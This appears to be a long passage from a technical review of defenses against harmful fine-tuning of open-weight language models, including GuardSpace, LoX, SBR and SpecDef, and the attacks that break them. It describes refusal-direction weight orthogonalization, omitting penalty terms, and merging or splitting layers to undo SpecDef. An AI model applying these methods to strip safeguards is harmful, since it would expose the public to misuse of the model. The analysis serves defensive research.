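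The attack that clearly beat SEAM, weight orthogonalization, involved no harmful fine-tuning. It finds the direction in the model's activations that carries refusal and edits the weights so that they can no longer write to it. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. SEAM is designed so that following the harmful gradient damages the model's capabilities, but this attack doesn't use that gradient. Further training on 500 varied and detailed refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. Wang and colleagues did not combine orthogonalization with a joint objective, and they leave attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving capability to future work.

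## Training outside the protected directions

SEAM defends only against training along the harmful gradient, while other defenses restrict fine-tuning more broadly. Some limit how far the weights or activations can move. Others define a protected subspace, a set of weight or activation directions in which training is not allowed to change the model. An attacker who knows the restriction can look for a harmful model that satisfies it, and one who holds the weights can often train without the restriction.

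### Limits on distance and direction

A distance limit is the simplest. The provider starts from safe weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tunes on the user's data with a penalty for moving away from them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

Lisa, a 2024 defense for fine-tuning services, uses such a penalty while alternating between training on the user's data and on safety examples. A drift penalty similarly keeps activations close to those of the original model.

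Other defenses restrict the direction of weight updates. They often subtract the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and treat the difference as the safety direction. Safe LoRA and AsFT keep updates along such directions and suppress the rest. SaLoRA does nearly the opposite, confining the changes from training to a space orthogonal to the model's safety features. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a limit on activations with a projection that the defender computes once, from the aligned model, and applies to every weight update.

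GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), works from harmful prompts instead of weight differences. The provider runs 520 such prompts through the safe model and records the inputs $X$ that reach each linear layer. The null space of these inputs is the set of directions in which none of them has any component. If $\hat Q$ contains the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ with eigenvalue zero, then $P=\hat Q\hat Q^\top$ projects onto the null space, and $Px=0$ for every recorded input $x$. During fine-tuning the layer computes

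$$(W'+BAP)\,x ,$$

where $W'$ is frozen and $B$ and $A$ are the trainable LoRA matrices. On a recorded input the second term is zero whatever $B$ and $A$ become, so the layer's output can't change. GuardSpace also starts $B$ and $A$ from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, of which a tenth were harmful and the rest were math problems. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 56.0% of the model's replies to unseen harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 3.6% with GuardSpace. Math accuracy was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 23.8% with LoRA. Doubling the harmful share of the data made little difference.

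The guarantee covers only inputs in the span of the recorded ones, and protection on other inputs depends on generalization. When the projector was built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies were harmful, and with more than 220 the rate levelled off at 4% to 6%. However, each added prompt can shrink the null space. Most layers of Llama-2-7B take inputs with 4,096 dimensions, so 520 prompts of eight tokens could in principle span the whole space and leave no null space. Activations tend to be concentrated in fewer directions than that, and in practice eigenvalues below some cutoff are presumably treated as zero.

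### What remains after release

| Defense | What it does | When it acts | What an open-weight attacker faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | Penalizes distance from the safe weights | During fine-tuning | Nothing |
| AsFT | Penalizes movement outside the alignment direction | During fine-tuning | Nothing |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the finished update onto alignment directions | After fine-tuning | Nothing |
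| GuardSpace | Cancels the update's effect on harmful inputs | During fine-tuning | Nothing |
| LoX | Enlarges the safety update | Before release | A larger safety update to overcome |

The first four defenses are rules about training, so they hold only when the provider does the training. In GuardSpace's ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed the projector $P$ but kept the special starting point, and 52.0% of replies were harmful, almost as many as with no defense. An attacker who leaves out $P$ would be running the same experiment.

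LoX is different because it changes the released weights. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the safety update $\Delta W$, the difference between the aligned and base weights, and add more of its largest components:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,U_kU_k^\top\Delta W .$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ leading left singular vectors of $\Delta W$. The main tests used $k = 6$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, which made the model's safety update 2.25 times as large in those six directions and left it unchanged in all others. Perin and colleagues found that the original model was in a narrow safe region of weight space, while the extrapolated model was in a broad, flat one that the same fine-tuning no longer moved it out of.

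In a Llama-2-7B model aligned for the study, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples led to harmful replies on 63% of test prompts without LoX and 9% with it. An attack that uses ten examples to give the model an obedient new identity led to harmful replies on 84.3% of prompts without LoX and 42.3% with it. But when the model had been aligned with about a third as much data, LoX raised the identity attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral-7B, LoX barely helped against fine-tuning on Alpaca.

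Perin and colleagues also tried higher learning rates and up to six passes over the data, but only on two harmless datasets, one of general instructions and one of math problems. At the highest learning rate on the math problems, LoX gave no benefit. They did not try the stronger settings on harmful data or test an attack aimed at the extrapolation itself. If an attack has to reverse the safety update along those six directions, making the update 2.25 times as large might make the attack take 2.25 times as long, which an attacker can easily manage. The flat region could make the true factor larger, and a longer training run on harmful data would have measured it.

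Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to build a null-space restriction into the released model. They add a gate after the last transformer layer that leaves the model's outputs unchanged but blocks the gradient of any example whose hidden states are close to those of known harmful data. Their threat model excludes attackers who delete or bypass the gate. In all six of their tests, the attack did not change the model's harmfulness at all. They had set the gate's threshold to block every harmful example they held, and the attack used examples from that collection, so the gate was almost certain to block every gradient and leave the model unchanged.

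### How much a projection slows an attack

Suppose the provider does control training and projects every update away from a protected subspace. Let $g$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $P$ the projection onto the directions that stay open. A small step $-\eta Pg$ changes the harmful loss by about

$$-\eta\,g^\top Pg=-\eta\,\|Pg\|^2 .$$

If the projection removes 90% of the gradient's squared length, then $\|Pg\|^2=0.1\,\|g\|^2$, and each step still reduces the attacker's loss, but only by a tenth as much as it otherwise would. An attack that took 50 steps might now take 500. With an optimizer that rescales every step to a fixed length, it might take only about 160, because $\|Pg\|$ is still 32% of $\|g\|$.

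Whether it gets all the way down is a separate matter. Take two harmful losses over a pair of parameters, and let the defense freeze $u$:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=(\sqrt{0.9}\,u+\sqrt{0.1}\,v-1)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_2=(u-\sqrt{0.9})^2+(v-\sqrt{0.1})^2 .$$

At $(0,0)$ both losses equal 1 and have the same gradient, and freezing $u$ removes 90% of the gradient's squared length. With $\mathcal{L}_1$ the attacker can still reduce the loss to zero by moving $v$ alone, though $v$ has to travel 3.2 times as far as the direct route. With $\mathcal{L}_2$ the attacker can't get the loss below 0.9, because the parameters can't compensate for each other as they can in $\mathcal{L}_1$. A defender can't tell from the initial gradient which case applies, so reporting only how much of the gradient a projection removes doesn't show that the attack will fail.

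GuardSpace can do better than 90% on the inputs it covers. The gradient for a linear layer is a sum over tokens, $\sum_t\delta_t x_t^\top$, where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at its output. The projector replaces each $x_t$ with $Px_t$, which is zero for every covered input, so those tokens contribute nothing. Zhang and colleagues recorded inputs from harmful prompts, but an attacker's data also include harmful answers. The tokens of those answers can still contribute to the gradient wherever their inputs to the layer fall outside the span of the recorded ones.

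Springer and colleagues argue that null-space projections address only the start of training, because curvature later bends the path toward safety-sensitive directions. A projector applied at every step keeps the weights out of a fixed subspace regardless of curvature. The argument still has some force, because the directions that matter for safety may change as the weights change, while the projector stays as the provider first computed it.

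### Harmful models within the limits

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of redundancy in real models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on distance from the safe weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful replies to unseen harmful requests rose from 8% to 73%.

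The weights had kept moving, but around the starting point instead of away from it. Two models that are each 0.9 from the same point can be up to 1.8 apart. A tighter limit might have stopped the attack, but fine-tuning the same model on an ordinary sentiment task, with no penalty, moved the weights by more than 2. A limit loose enough to allow that much ordinary learning would also allow the harmful model, which was less than half as far from the starting point.

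A similar test penalized activation drift, the average distance across all layers between the fine-tuned model's activations and the safe model's. Between steps 120 and 480, drift stayed near 35, below the level in ordinary fine-tuning, while the share of harmful replies rose from 12% to 59%.

These tests used penalties alone rather than complete defenses. Lisa adds safety examples to its penalty, and Vaccine trains a model to tolerate drift but doesn't limit drift afterwards. Lu and colleagues tested both separately, mixing 10% harmful data into the sentiment task. The share of harmful replies was 52.5% with Lisa, 61.4% with Vaccine and 67.8% with no defense. But *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports only 1.9% for Lisa on the same task with the same share of harmful data. Their attack was much weaker, reaching 11.4% without a defense, and they used a different model to judge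 the replies. Lisa also reduced accuracy far more in their tests, to 74.5% compared with 94.3% in the tests by Lu and colleagues, so it may have restricted training more tightly there. The stress tests are therefore better evidence against distance as a measure of safety than against any tuned version of Lisa.

### Attacks in random directions

Lu and colleagues then restricted the attack itself. For a weight matrix $W$ they allowed only changes of the form

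$$\Delta W=BA^\top ,$$

where $A$ is a random vector that stays fixed and $B$ is a vector that the attacker trains. This is LoRA at its smallest possible rank, with half of it frozen at random. They ran the attack with eight different choices of $A$, and every run ended with more than 65% harmful replies. The eight weight changes were almost exactly orthogonal to one another, with cosines below 0.01.

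Suppose that harmful behavior could return only through a small set of $d$ directions in a space of $n$. A random direction has on average only $d/n$ of its squared length in that set, so a randomly restricted attack would make almost no progress, and eight successes in eight attempts would be extremely unlikely. The result suggests that harmful directions are plentiful, and that a defender who blocks the ones found in a sample of attacks leaves many others open.

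Lu and colleagues support this with a short proof. The gradient for $B$ is $(\nabla_W\mathcal{L})A$, which is zero only if $A$ lies in the null space of $\nabla_W\mathcal{L}$. A random vector $A$ almost surely doesn't, so some step lowers the harmful loss. The proof doesn't show how large that step is or where the run ends up, so the argument depends mainly on the eight runs.

Those runs show less than they might seem to, because $B$ was free and each run therefore allowed far more than one direction. If the adapters sat on every linear layer, as in the paper's standard setup, the attacker could still adjust about 1.4 million parameters, which is a tiny fraction of the model's eight billion but plenty for learning to comply with harmful requests.

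The orthogonality also follows from the design. For two runs $i$ and $j$,

$$\cos(\Delta W_i,\Delta W_j)=\cos(A_i,A_j)\,\cos(B_i,B_j),$$

and the first factor is close to zero for any two random vectors of this size. All eight runs could have learned the same $B$. They would then have written the same change into a layer's output and merely triggered it from different features of the input. So the test shows that an attacker has many choices on the input side of a layer, and it leaves open whether the same is true of the output side. It also ran without a projector, so it doesn't show that random directions would get past GuardSpace, which cancels exactly the part of $A$ that recorded harmful inputs activate.

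An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion as the random runs. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified the neurons most important to safety and froze them during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Freezing preserved safety only when the attack used ten examples and more than half of the neurons were frozen. The paper suggests that freezing otherwise failed because fine-tuning builds new pathways around the frozen neurons.

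### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Protecting a safety subspace makes sense only if such a subspace exists and ordinary learning can mostly proceed without using it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters. Their candidates were the largest components of two weight changes, one from ordinary alignment training and one from training a base model only on safe answers.

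Researchers fine-tuned models on either math problems or harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay inside a candidate subspace. The candidate captured the same share of both updates, and no more than a random subspace of the same size, whereas a subspace specific to safety should capture more of the harmful update. The captured part had an unusually strong effect, but it raised math scores as readily as harmfulness. The candidates seem to contain directions to which the model is sensitive in general.

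They then fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data and tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. This lowered harmfulness and math accuracy together. On the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, a projection that preserved a third of the gain in math accuracy also preserved about two-fifths of the rise in harmfulness. But the unfiltered attack was mild. It raised harmfulness on that model only from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale, so small differences between the filter's effects on harmfulness and math accuracy would be hard to detect.

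The third experiment dropped the candidates and compared whole updates. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are orthonormal bases for the main directions of two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)},$$

which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Harmful training undoes alignment, so those two updates ought to share the most. Instead, the largest overlap in the aligned models was between harmful training and math training. In the models trained only on safe answers, it was between math training and safety training.

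Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on math prompts with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The activations on the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with those on the math prompts.

These results count against methods that derive a safety subspace from a weight difference. They are weaker evidence against GuardSpace, which kept harmful replies near 3% while the model still learned its tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues expect any linear filter to reduce usefulness about as much as it reduces harm, but GuardSpace didn't do so on its three fairly narrow tasks. Even when the main directions of two sets of activations overlap, many minor directions remain, and those may be enough for a model to learn to classify news or do school math.

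The findings are also compatible with the success of weight orthogonalization against SEAM. Editing out one activation direction can be enough to switch refusals off, but there can be other ways to do it, so protecting that direction blocks one attack and can leave others open.

### Anchoring the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues conclude that a defender should restrict the model's output, where there is less redundancy. After a model has read a prompt, each possible next token $t$ gets the score $h^\top w_t$, where $h$ is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and $w_t$ is a fixed vector for $t$. The model can begin a harmful answer only if $h$ moves toward the vectors for the answer's opening words, no matter how the earlier layers change.

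Their defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), holds $h$ in place for a few harmful prompts called anchors. The provider records the safe model's final hidden state $h_{\text{ref}}(x')$ for each anchor $x'$, and then fine-tunes on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x'}\|h_\theta(x')-h_{\text{ref}}(x')\|^2 ,$$

with $K=8$ anchors and $\lambda=50$ in the main tests.

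With the penalty, models gave harmful replies to an average of 5.7% of harmful requests across four tasks with 10% harmful data, compared with 70.7% without a defense. Task performance was unchanged, and the protection lasted through 50 passes over the data. With 30% harmful data, the harmful reply rate was 7.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and 10.3% on Gemma-1.1-7B. Moving the penalty to an earlier layer removed most of its effect. The rate was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9% at layer 30, compared with 5.8% at layer 32, the final layer. This is consistent with the idea that later layers can rebuild what a restriction on an earlier layer prevents.

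A single anchor worked nearly as well as eight. Lu and colleagues attribute this to harmful prompts clustering together in the safe model. The final hidden states of harmful prompts were an average of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But all the harmless prompts came from the sentiment task, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between a classification exercise and a question. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would have been a more informative comparison.

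None of these attacks was designed around the anchors. The closest was a backdoor test in which half of the harmful training prompts ended in a trigger word and were paired with harmful answers, while the other half were paired with refusals. The trigger gave the model a way to tell attack prompts from the anchors. With the trigger present, SBR still limited harmful replies to 4.7%, compared with 65.7% for the undefended control. This result is encouraging, but the same trigger could have been used against any defense.

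A tailored attack would start with what the penalty doesn't constrain. The final hidden state at the end of the prompt determines only the first token of the reply. Later tokens depend on activations in the lower layers, which SBR doesn't restrict directly. A model that starts to refuse normally continues to do so, but training can change this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that constraining the first few output tokens is not enough against harmful fine-tuning data. That conclusion is based on a different method, the training objective that Qi and colleagues designed in 2024, so it is a reason to test SBR this way but doesn't predict the result. The test should score whole replies, including any that open with a refusal, and check whether training can move other harmful prompts away from the anchors without moving the anchors.

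An attacker with open weights does not need an attack tailored to SBR. SBR does not change the model before fine-tuning, and protects it only through a penalty term in the provider's loss. An attacker who runs the training can leave that term out, and is then attacking an ordinary safety-trained model. When Lu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, 67.8% of replies were harmful at $\lambda=0$, the same as for the undefended control.

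## Restructuring the weights to undo slowed training

A defense for a released model has to be part of the weights. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, rewrites a few weight matrices so that the model gives the same answers but breaks under most fine-tuning. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, presented the method as a lock on all further training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports wider tests of the method and an attack that undoes it. Domenic Rosati led both projects and the earlier work on RepNoise.

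### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues call the general strategy convergence-rate control. The defender tries to make training take more steps than the attacker's budget allows, and removes nothing from the model.

A defender might try to slow harmful fine-tuning in three ways. The first is to release weights that are stuck in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape one by adding noise. The second is to move the weights far from any harmful model, but pretrained weights start close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

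Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ diverges along any direction whose curvature is above $2/\eta$, as the example for TAR showed, and the same learning rate applies to every direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of $10^5$, and the attacker needs to move along another with a curvature of 1. The learning rate has to stay below $2\times10^{-5}$, so each step covers at most 0.002% of the remaining distance, and covering half the distance takes about 35,000 steps. Without the sharp direction, a learning rate of 1 would cover the whole distance in one step.

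More generally, let $L$ be an upper limit on the curvature. Nesterov's accelerated method has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients. It brings a convex loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the minimum. Multiplying $L$ by 10,000 multiplies this number by 100. For plain gradient descent on a loss that isn't convex, the corresponding number grows with $L^2$. Both formulas give a number of steps that always suffices, so a large $L$ doesn't prove that a particular run will be slow.

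Rosati and colleagues found that many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$. If training is stable only at smaller rates, the attacker should have no learning rate that works.

### How SpecDef raises curvature

A defender can't set the curvature of a large network directly, but can change it through the weight matrices. The simplest example is a network with three single-number weights, $f=d\,b\,a\,x$. Its second derivative with respect to $a$ and $d$ is $bx$, so a larger $b$ means more curvature.

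In a real network, parts of the Hessian $H$ (the table of all second derivatives) have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix. Rosati and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ \rho\,s_A\,s_C\,\sigma_1(B) .$$

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along different directions. The largest is $\sigma_1$, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$. The factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the stretched directions of neighboring matrices line up.

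Enlarging a matrix alone would change the model's answers, so SpecDef adds a layer that compensates. The defender writes a chosen matrix as $\theta=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and multiplies the largest ones by $\alpha$ to get $\tilde\Sigma$. Two matrices then replace the original one:

$$\tilde\theta=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top,\qquad C_{\text{new}}=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top,\qquad C_{\text{new}}\tilde\theta=\theta .$$

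If a matrix stretches two directions by 3 and 1, multiplying the larger value by 1,000 makes it stretch them by 3,000 and 1. The inserted layer then shrinks the first direction by a factor of 1,000, which brings its overall stretch back to 3.

The procedure needs no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks changed by at most one point.

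In the small network, the added curvature comes from the inserted weight. Replacing $b$ with $b'=\alpha b$ and inserting $c=1/\alpha$ gives $f=d\,c\,b'a\,x$. The second derivative with respect to $a$ and $d$ is still $bx$, because $\alpha$ cancels, but the one with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $\alpha\,d\,b\,x$. A small change to $c$ now affects the output $\alpha$ times as much as it would if the inserted weight were 1 and $b$ were unscaled. The published proof uses the derivative with respect to $a$ and $d$, but the numerical check in the same paper uses the one with respect to $a$ and $c$.

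### Attacks with ordinary and curvature-aware optimizers

In the main tests, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. One target was a Llama-3.1-8B model whose biosecurity knowledge had been suppressed with an unlearning method called ELM. They trained it on some WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on others. A run ended when the model answered over 60% of the test questions correctly or when its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, doubled on Wikipedia text. They counted doubled perplexity as divergence and a success for the defense. Without SpecDef, the attack succeeded in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate.

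An attacker who knows that a defense works through curvature can choose an optimizer that corrects for it. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and adjust the steps accordingly. Muon evens out the singular values of each matrix's update so that no direction dominates. Muon was a sensible choice because *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* (2026) also found that outsized singular values slow transformer training and that Muon suppresses them.

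The table gives the multipliers at which training broke down across all the learning rates tested, with three random seeds for each setting.

| Optimizer | Attack | Largest multiplier that some runs survived | Smallest multiplier at which every run diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | WMDP-Bio, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| AdamW | BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AdamW with LoRA | BeaverTails, GPT-OSS-20B | 1,000 | 10,000 |
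| Sophia | WMDP-Bio, Llama-3.1-8B | None tested | 1,000 |
| AdaHessian | WMDP-Bio, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Muon | WMDP-Bio, Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In the BeaverTails attacks with a multiplier of 10,000 and learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, every run ended at the first check, after ten steps. At least one in three had not diverged, so those runs must have ended because more than 60% of the model's replies were harmful. The undefended model took 63 to 96 steps to reach that level at the same learning rates. The defense therefore made some attacks faster, and an attacker can repeat a failed run.

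Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that small multipliers can speed up training and say they don't intend such multipliers as protection. Muon also trained faster with SpecDef at its highest learning rate, needing 140 steps on average with a multiplier of 1,000, compared with 316 without SpecDef.

The speed-up suggests trying a learning rate below $10^{-6}$, a simple response that the Llama tests left out. The researchers chose their range by finding the rates at which the undefended model learned within the allotted steps. In the defended model, updates to the inserted layers have a much larger effect, so a rate too low for the original model might work well. This fits Muon's results at a multiplier of 10,000, where runs survived only at the lowest of its three rates.

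An image experiment by Rosati and colleagues offers some support. They applied SpecDef to a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that no longer produced Van Gogh's style, then tried to restore the style with LoRA. With a multiplier of 10,000, an attack at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ failed. At $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, the images resembled the Van Gogh references about as closely as those from an undefended model after the attack. Lowering the rate therefore defeated the defense, provided that every comparison uses the same undefended run at $10^{-4}$, as the paper's definition suggests.

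In a toy experiment on separating two intertwined spirals, however, the accuracy of a network trained with Adam still fell from 80.6% to 64.8% after SpecDef, even though the researchers searched learning rates down to $10^{-9}$. They also computed the network's full Hessian and found that most of the added curvature was in mixed second derivatives, which link weights in different layers. Sophia and AdaHessian don't estimate these derivatives, which helps explain their failure.

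Newton's method uses every second derivative, but it can also slow down when the curvature changes quickly from one point to the next. Larger singular values allow the curvature to change faster, but Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show that it must. The theoretical case against second-order attacks is therefore weaker than the case against gradient descent. Another test could use the optimizer in *Spectra* (2026), which directly suppresses a few dominant directions during training.

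### Merging, freezing and splitting layers

An attacker with the weights can change the model's structure as well as the optimizer. The easiest attack on SpecDef is to multiply each inserted layer by the enlarged matrix next to it, which restores the original matrix and removes the added curvature with almost no computation. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this attack. They didn't try to disguise the inserted layers, because they had a more general attack that they expected to defeat a disguised version too.

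Freezing the inserted layers should also work. In the small network, every second derivative that grows with $\alpha$ involves $c$, so holding $c$ fixed removes the problem. The same is true of matrices in exact arithmetic, because the inserted layer can only shrink changes to the enlarged matrix, and all other weights affect the output as before. The LoRA results seem to conflict with this, since LoRA freezes all the existing weights. The two would be consistent if the trainable LoRA matrices were attached to the inserted layers, or if rounding errors at large multipliers caused part of the damage.

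The general attack is called layer injection, and it uses the defender's own technique in reverse. The attacker splits a matrix whose largest singular value is $M$ into $k$ factors:

$$\theta=\underbrace{(U\Sigma^{1/k}U^\top)\cdots(U\Sigma^{1/k}U^\top)}_{k-1\text{ factors}}\,(U\Sigma^{1/k}V^\top).$$

The product is unchanged, but the largest singular value of each factor is only $M^{1/k}$. No split into $k$ factors can bring all of these values below $M^{1/k}$, because the product's largest singular value, $M$, is at most the factors' largest singular values multiplied together. Theorem 8 in the paper extends this to a network with $n$ layers, where adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers is enough to bring every matrix's largest singular value down to $M^{1/k}$ or less.

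With $M=10^9$ and $k=4$, for example,

$$M^{1/k}=10^{9/4}\approx178 .$$

Rosati and colleagues tested the attack on one defended layer of the Llama model, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. The table shows $M^{1/k}$ for each case and whether training on WMDP-Bio recovered.

| Layers added | $M=10^5$ | $M=10^6$ | $M=10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ($k=1$) | 100,000: diverged | 1,000,000: diverged | $10^9$: diverged |
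| 1 ($k=2$) | 316: recovered in 130 steps | 1,000: diverged | 31,623: diverged |
| 2 ($k=3$) | 46: recovered in 80 steps | 100: recovered in 100 steps | 1,000: diverged |
| 3 ($k=4$) | 18: recovered in 30 steps | 32: recovered in 30 steps | 178: recovered in 30 steps |

The undefended model took 80 steps. Training recovered whenever the factors' largest singular value was 316 or less and diverged whenever it was 1,000 or more. The table treats the defender's multiplier as $M$, but the true $M$ also includes the matrix's original singular value, so the exact threshold is somewhat uncertain.

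Simpler attempts to shrink the large values failed. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, and naive rescaling both destroyed the model's numerical stability.

Theorem 8 limits the singular values of individual matrices, which does not necessarily limit curvature. If the attacker splits $b'$ in the small network into four factors and keeps training $c$, the second derivative with respect to $a$ and $c$ contains the product of all four factors, so it is as large as before. The evidence that splitting restores training therefore comes from the experiments.

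### What splitting costs

Each extra factor adds another matrix for every layer the attacker splits, so the size of the model grows linearly with $k$. The required $k$ grows much more slowly with the defender's multiplier. If training tolerates singular values up to $r$, the attacker needs

$$M^{1/k}\le r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ge\frac{\ln M}{\ln r}.$$

With $r=316$, this gives two, three and four factors for the three columns of the table, as in the experiment. The defender has to multiply $M$ by $r$ again to force the attacker to add one more factor. The defender can raise the multiplier freely until floating-point arithmetic breaks down, but squaring $M$ only doubles $k$.

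Defending every layer increases the number of parameters the attack requires. Rosati and colleagues did this with SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose safeguards otherwise failed within ten fine-tuning steps. SpecDef increased the model's size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defense by layer injection required about 4 times as many parameters as the defended model for a multiplier of $10^5$, 6 times for $10^6$ and 10 times for $10^7$.

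They also report that memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB, time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, and the parameter count to 4.99 billion. They appear to give these figures for the tenfold case, but memory use and parameter count are both about 5.7 times their starting values, which fits the sixfold case better.

The measured parameter count grew faster than the logarithm predicts. With a fixed $r$, a model that needed 4 times the parameters at $10^5$ should need only about 5.6 times at $10^7$. The growth is probably faster because $r$ falls as the network gets deeper. One layer with a moderately large singular value does little harm, but the effects of many such layers in a row multiply and can make the activations and gradients explode. The researchers saw this happen on the small model. Three measurements on one model are too few to show how the parameter count would grow for a large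 one.

The extra size is also temporary, because the attacker can multiply the linear factors back together after training to get a model of the original size. Merging SpecDef's inserted layers before training avoids the increase in size altogether.

### Which defenses share the limit

Rosati and colleagues argue that any defense based on slowing convergence is open to the same attack. They rely on Theorem 7, which covers networks of weight matrices and activation functions that act on each number separately. The theorem assumes that the inputs are limited in size and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives don't amplify anything by much more than a factor of 1. Inputs and activation functions can then add only a limited amount of curvature, so a defender who wants to raise curvature without limit has to do it through the weight matrices, which the attacker can split.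 They extend the argument to attention and normalization layers under further conditions.

The conclusion is plausible but broader than the proof. A defender might need only a large, fixed amount of curvature, and the theorem doesn't rule out getting it by other means. The case against using poor local minima or greater distance to slow training also rests on evidence about typical networks, so those two approaches are unpromising but not proven impossible. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) also try to slow relearning, and the limit applies to their method only if the delay comes from higher curvature.

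The theorem doesn't apply to most earlier defenses because they don't work this way. In models defended with RepNoise, TAR, RMU and several other methods, no weight matrix had a singular value above about 15, which is similar to the base model. Rosati and colleagues think these defenses instead make the loss unusually flat in the directions that matter for the attack.

If so, raising the curvature a little should help an attacker. The researchers applied SpecDef to 20 layers of each defended model, with a multiplier of only 10. RepNoise, which had withstood 510 steps of training on WMDP-Bio, now failed after 26 on average, and RMU failed after 23. However, the undefended control also trained faster, taking 20 steps instead of 100. The multiplier may simply have acted like a higher learning rate, which defeated these defenses by itself in the same study.

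Curvature-aware optimizers worked better here than against SpecDef. At its lowest learning rate, Sophia brought all six defended models tested above 60% on WMDP-Bio in fewer than 100 steps on average. Muon was much slower, and AdaHessian made TAR diverge in every run.

The theorem also doesn't cover filtering dangerous material out of pretraining, since the model then never acquires the knowledge. One strongly filtered model resisted the usual attack at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but exceeded 60% after about 200 steps when the researchers used many more examples in each update. They suspect that the filtering had left the attacker with poor gradients, but the larger amount of training could equally explain the result.

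For stronger guarantees, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking beyond training to hardware that verifies what software is running, functional encryption, and compiling models into a form that is harder to modify. These would restrict what an attacker can do with the weights.

### Safety without an attacker

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, from security, where someone is. They recommend convergence-rate control only for safety. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. With SpecDef in place, the user would get a visibly broken model instead of an unsafe one that seems to work.

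That benefit comes with a serious drawback, because SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A user who wants to adapt the model has to merge the layers first, and then faces the same accidental loss of safeguards as before. The researchers hope that later versions can target particular kinds of data by changing only the singular values that matter for that data.

They expect the resources needed for layer injection to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state developing weapons. Even this seems optimistic for SpecDef as published, because merging the layers takes only basic linear algebra, and one person who has done it can share the repaired weights with everyone else.

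## How much effort an attacker should spend

Undoing SpecDef takes some insight into how the defense works. Many other defenses can be broken without such insight, by running ordinary fine-tuning for longer or repeating it with different settings until something works. The difference matters because a defender may be able to fix a weakness that only one clever attack can find, but a defense that any patient attacker can break offered little protection to begin with. The SideStepper tests don't show whether the attack succeeded through insight or extra training, because it changed the objective and the amount of training at once.

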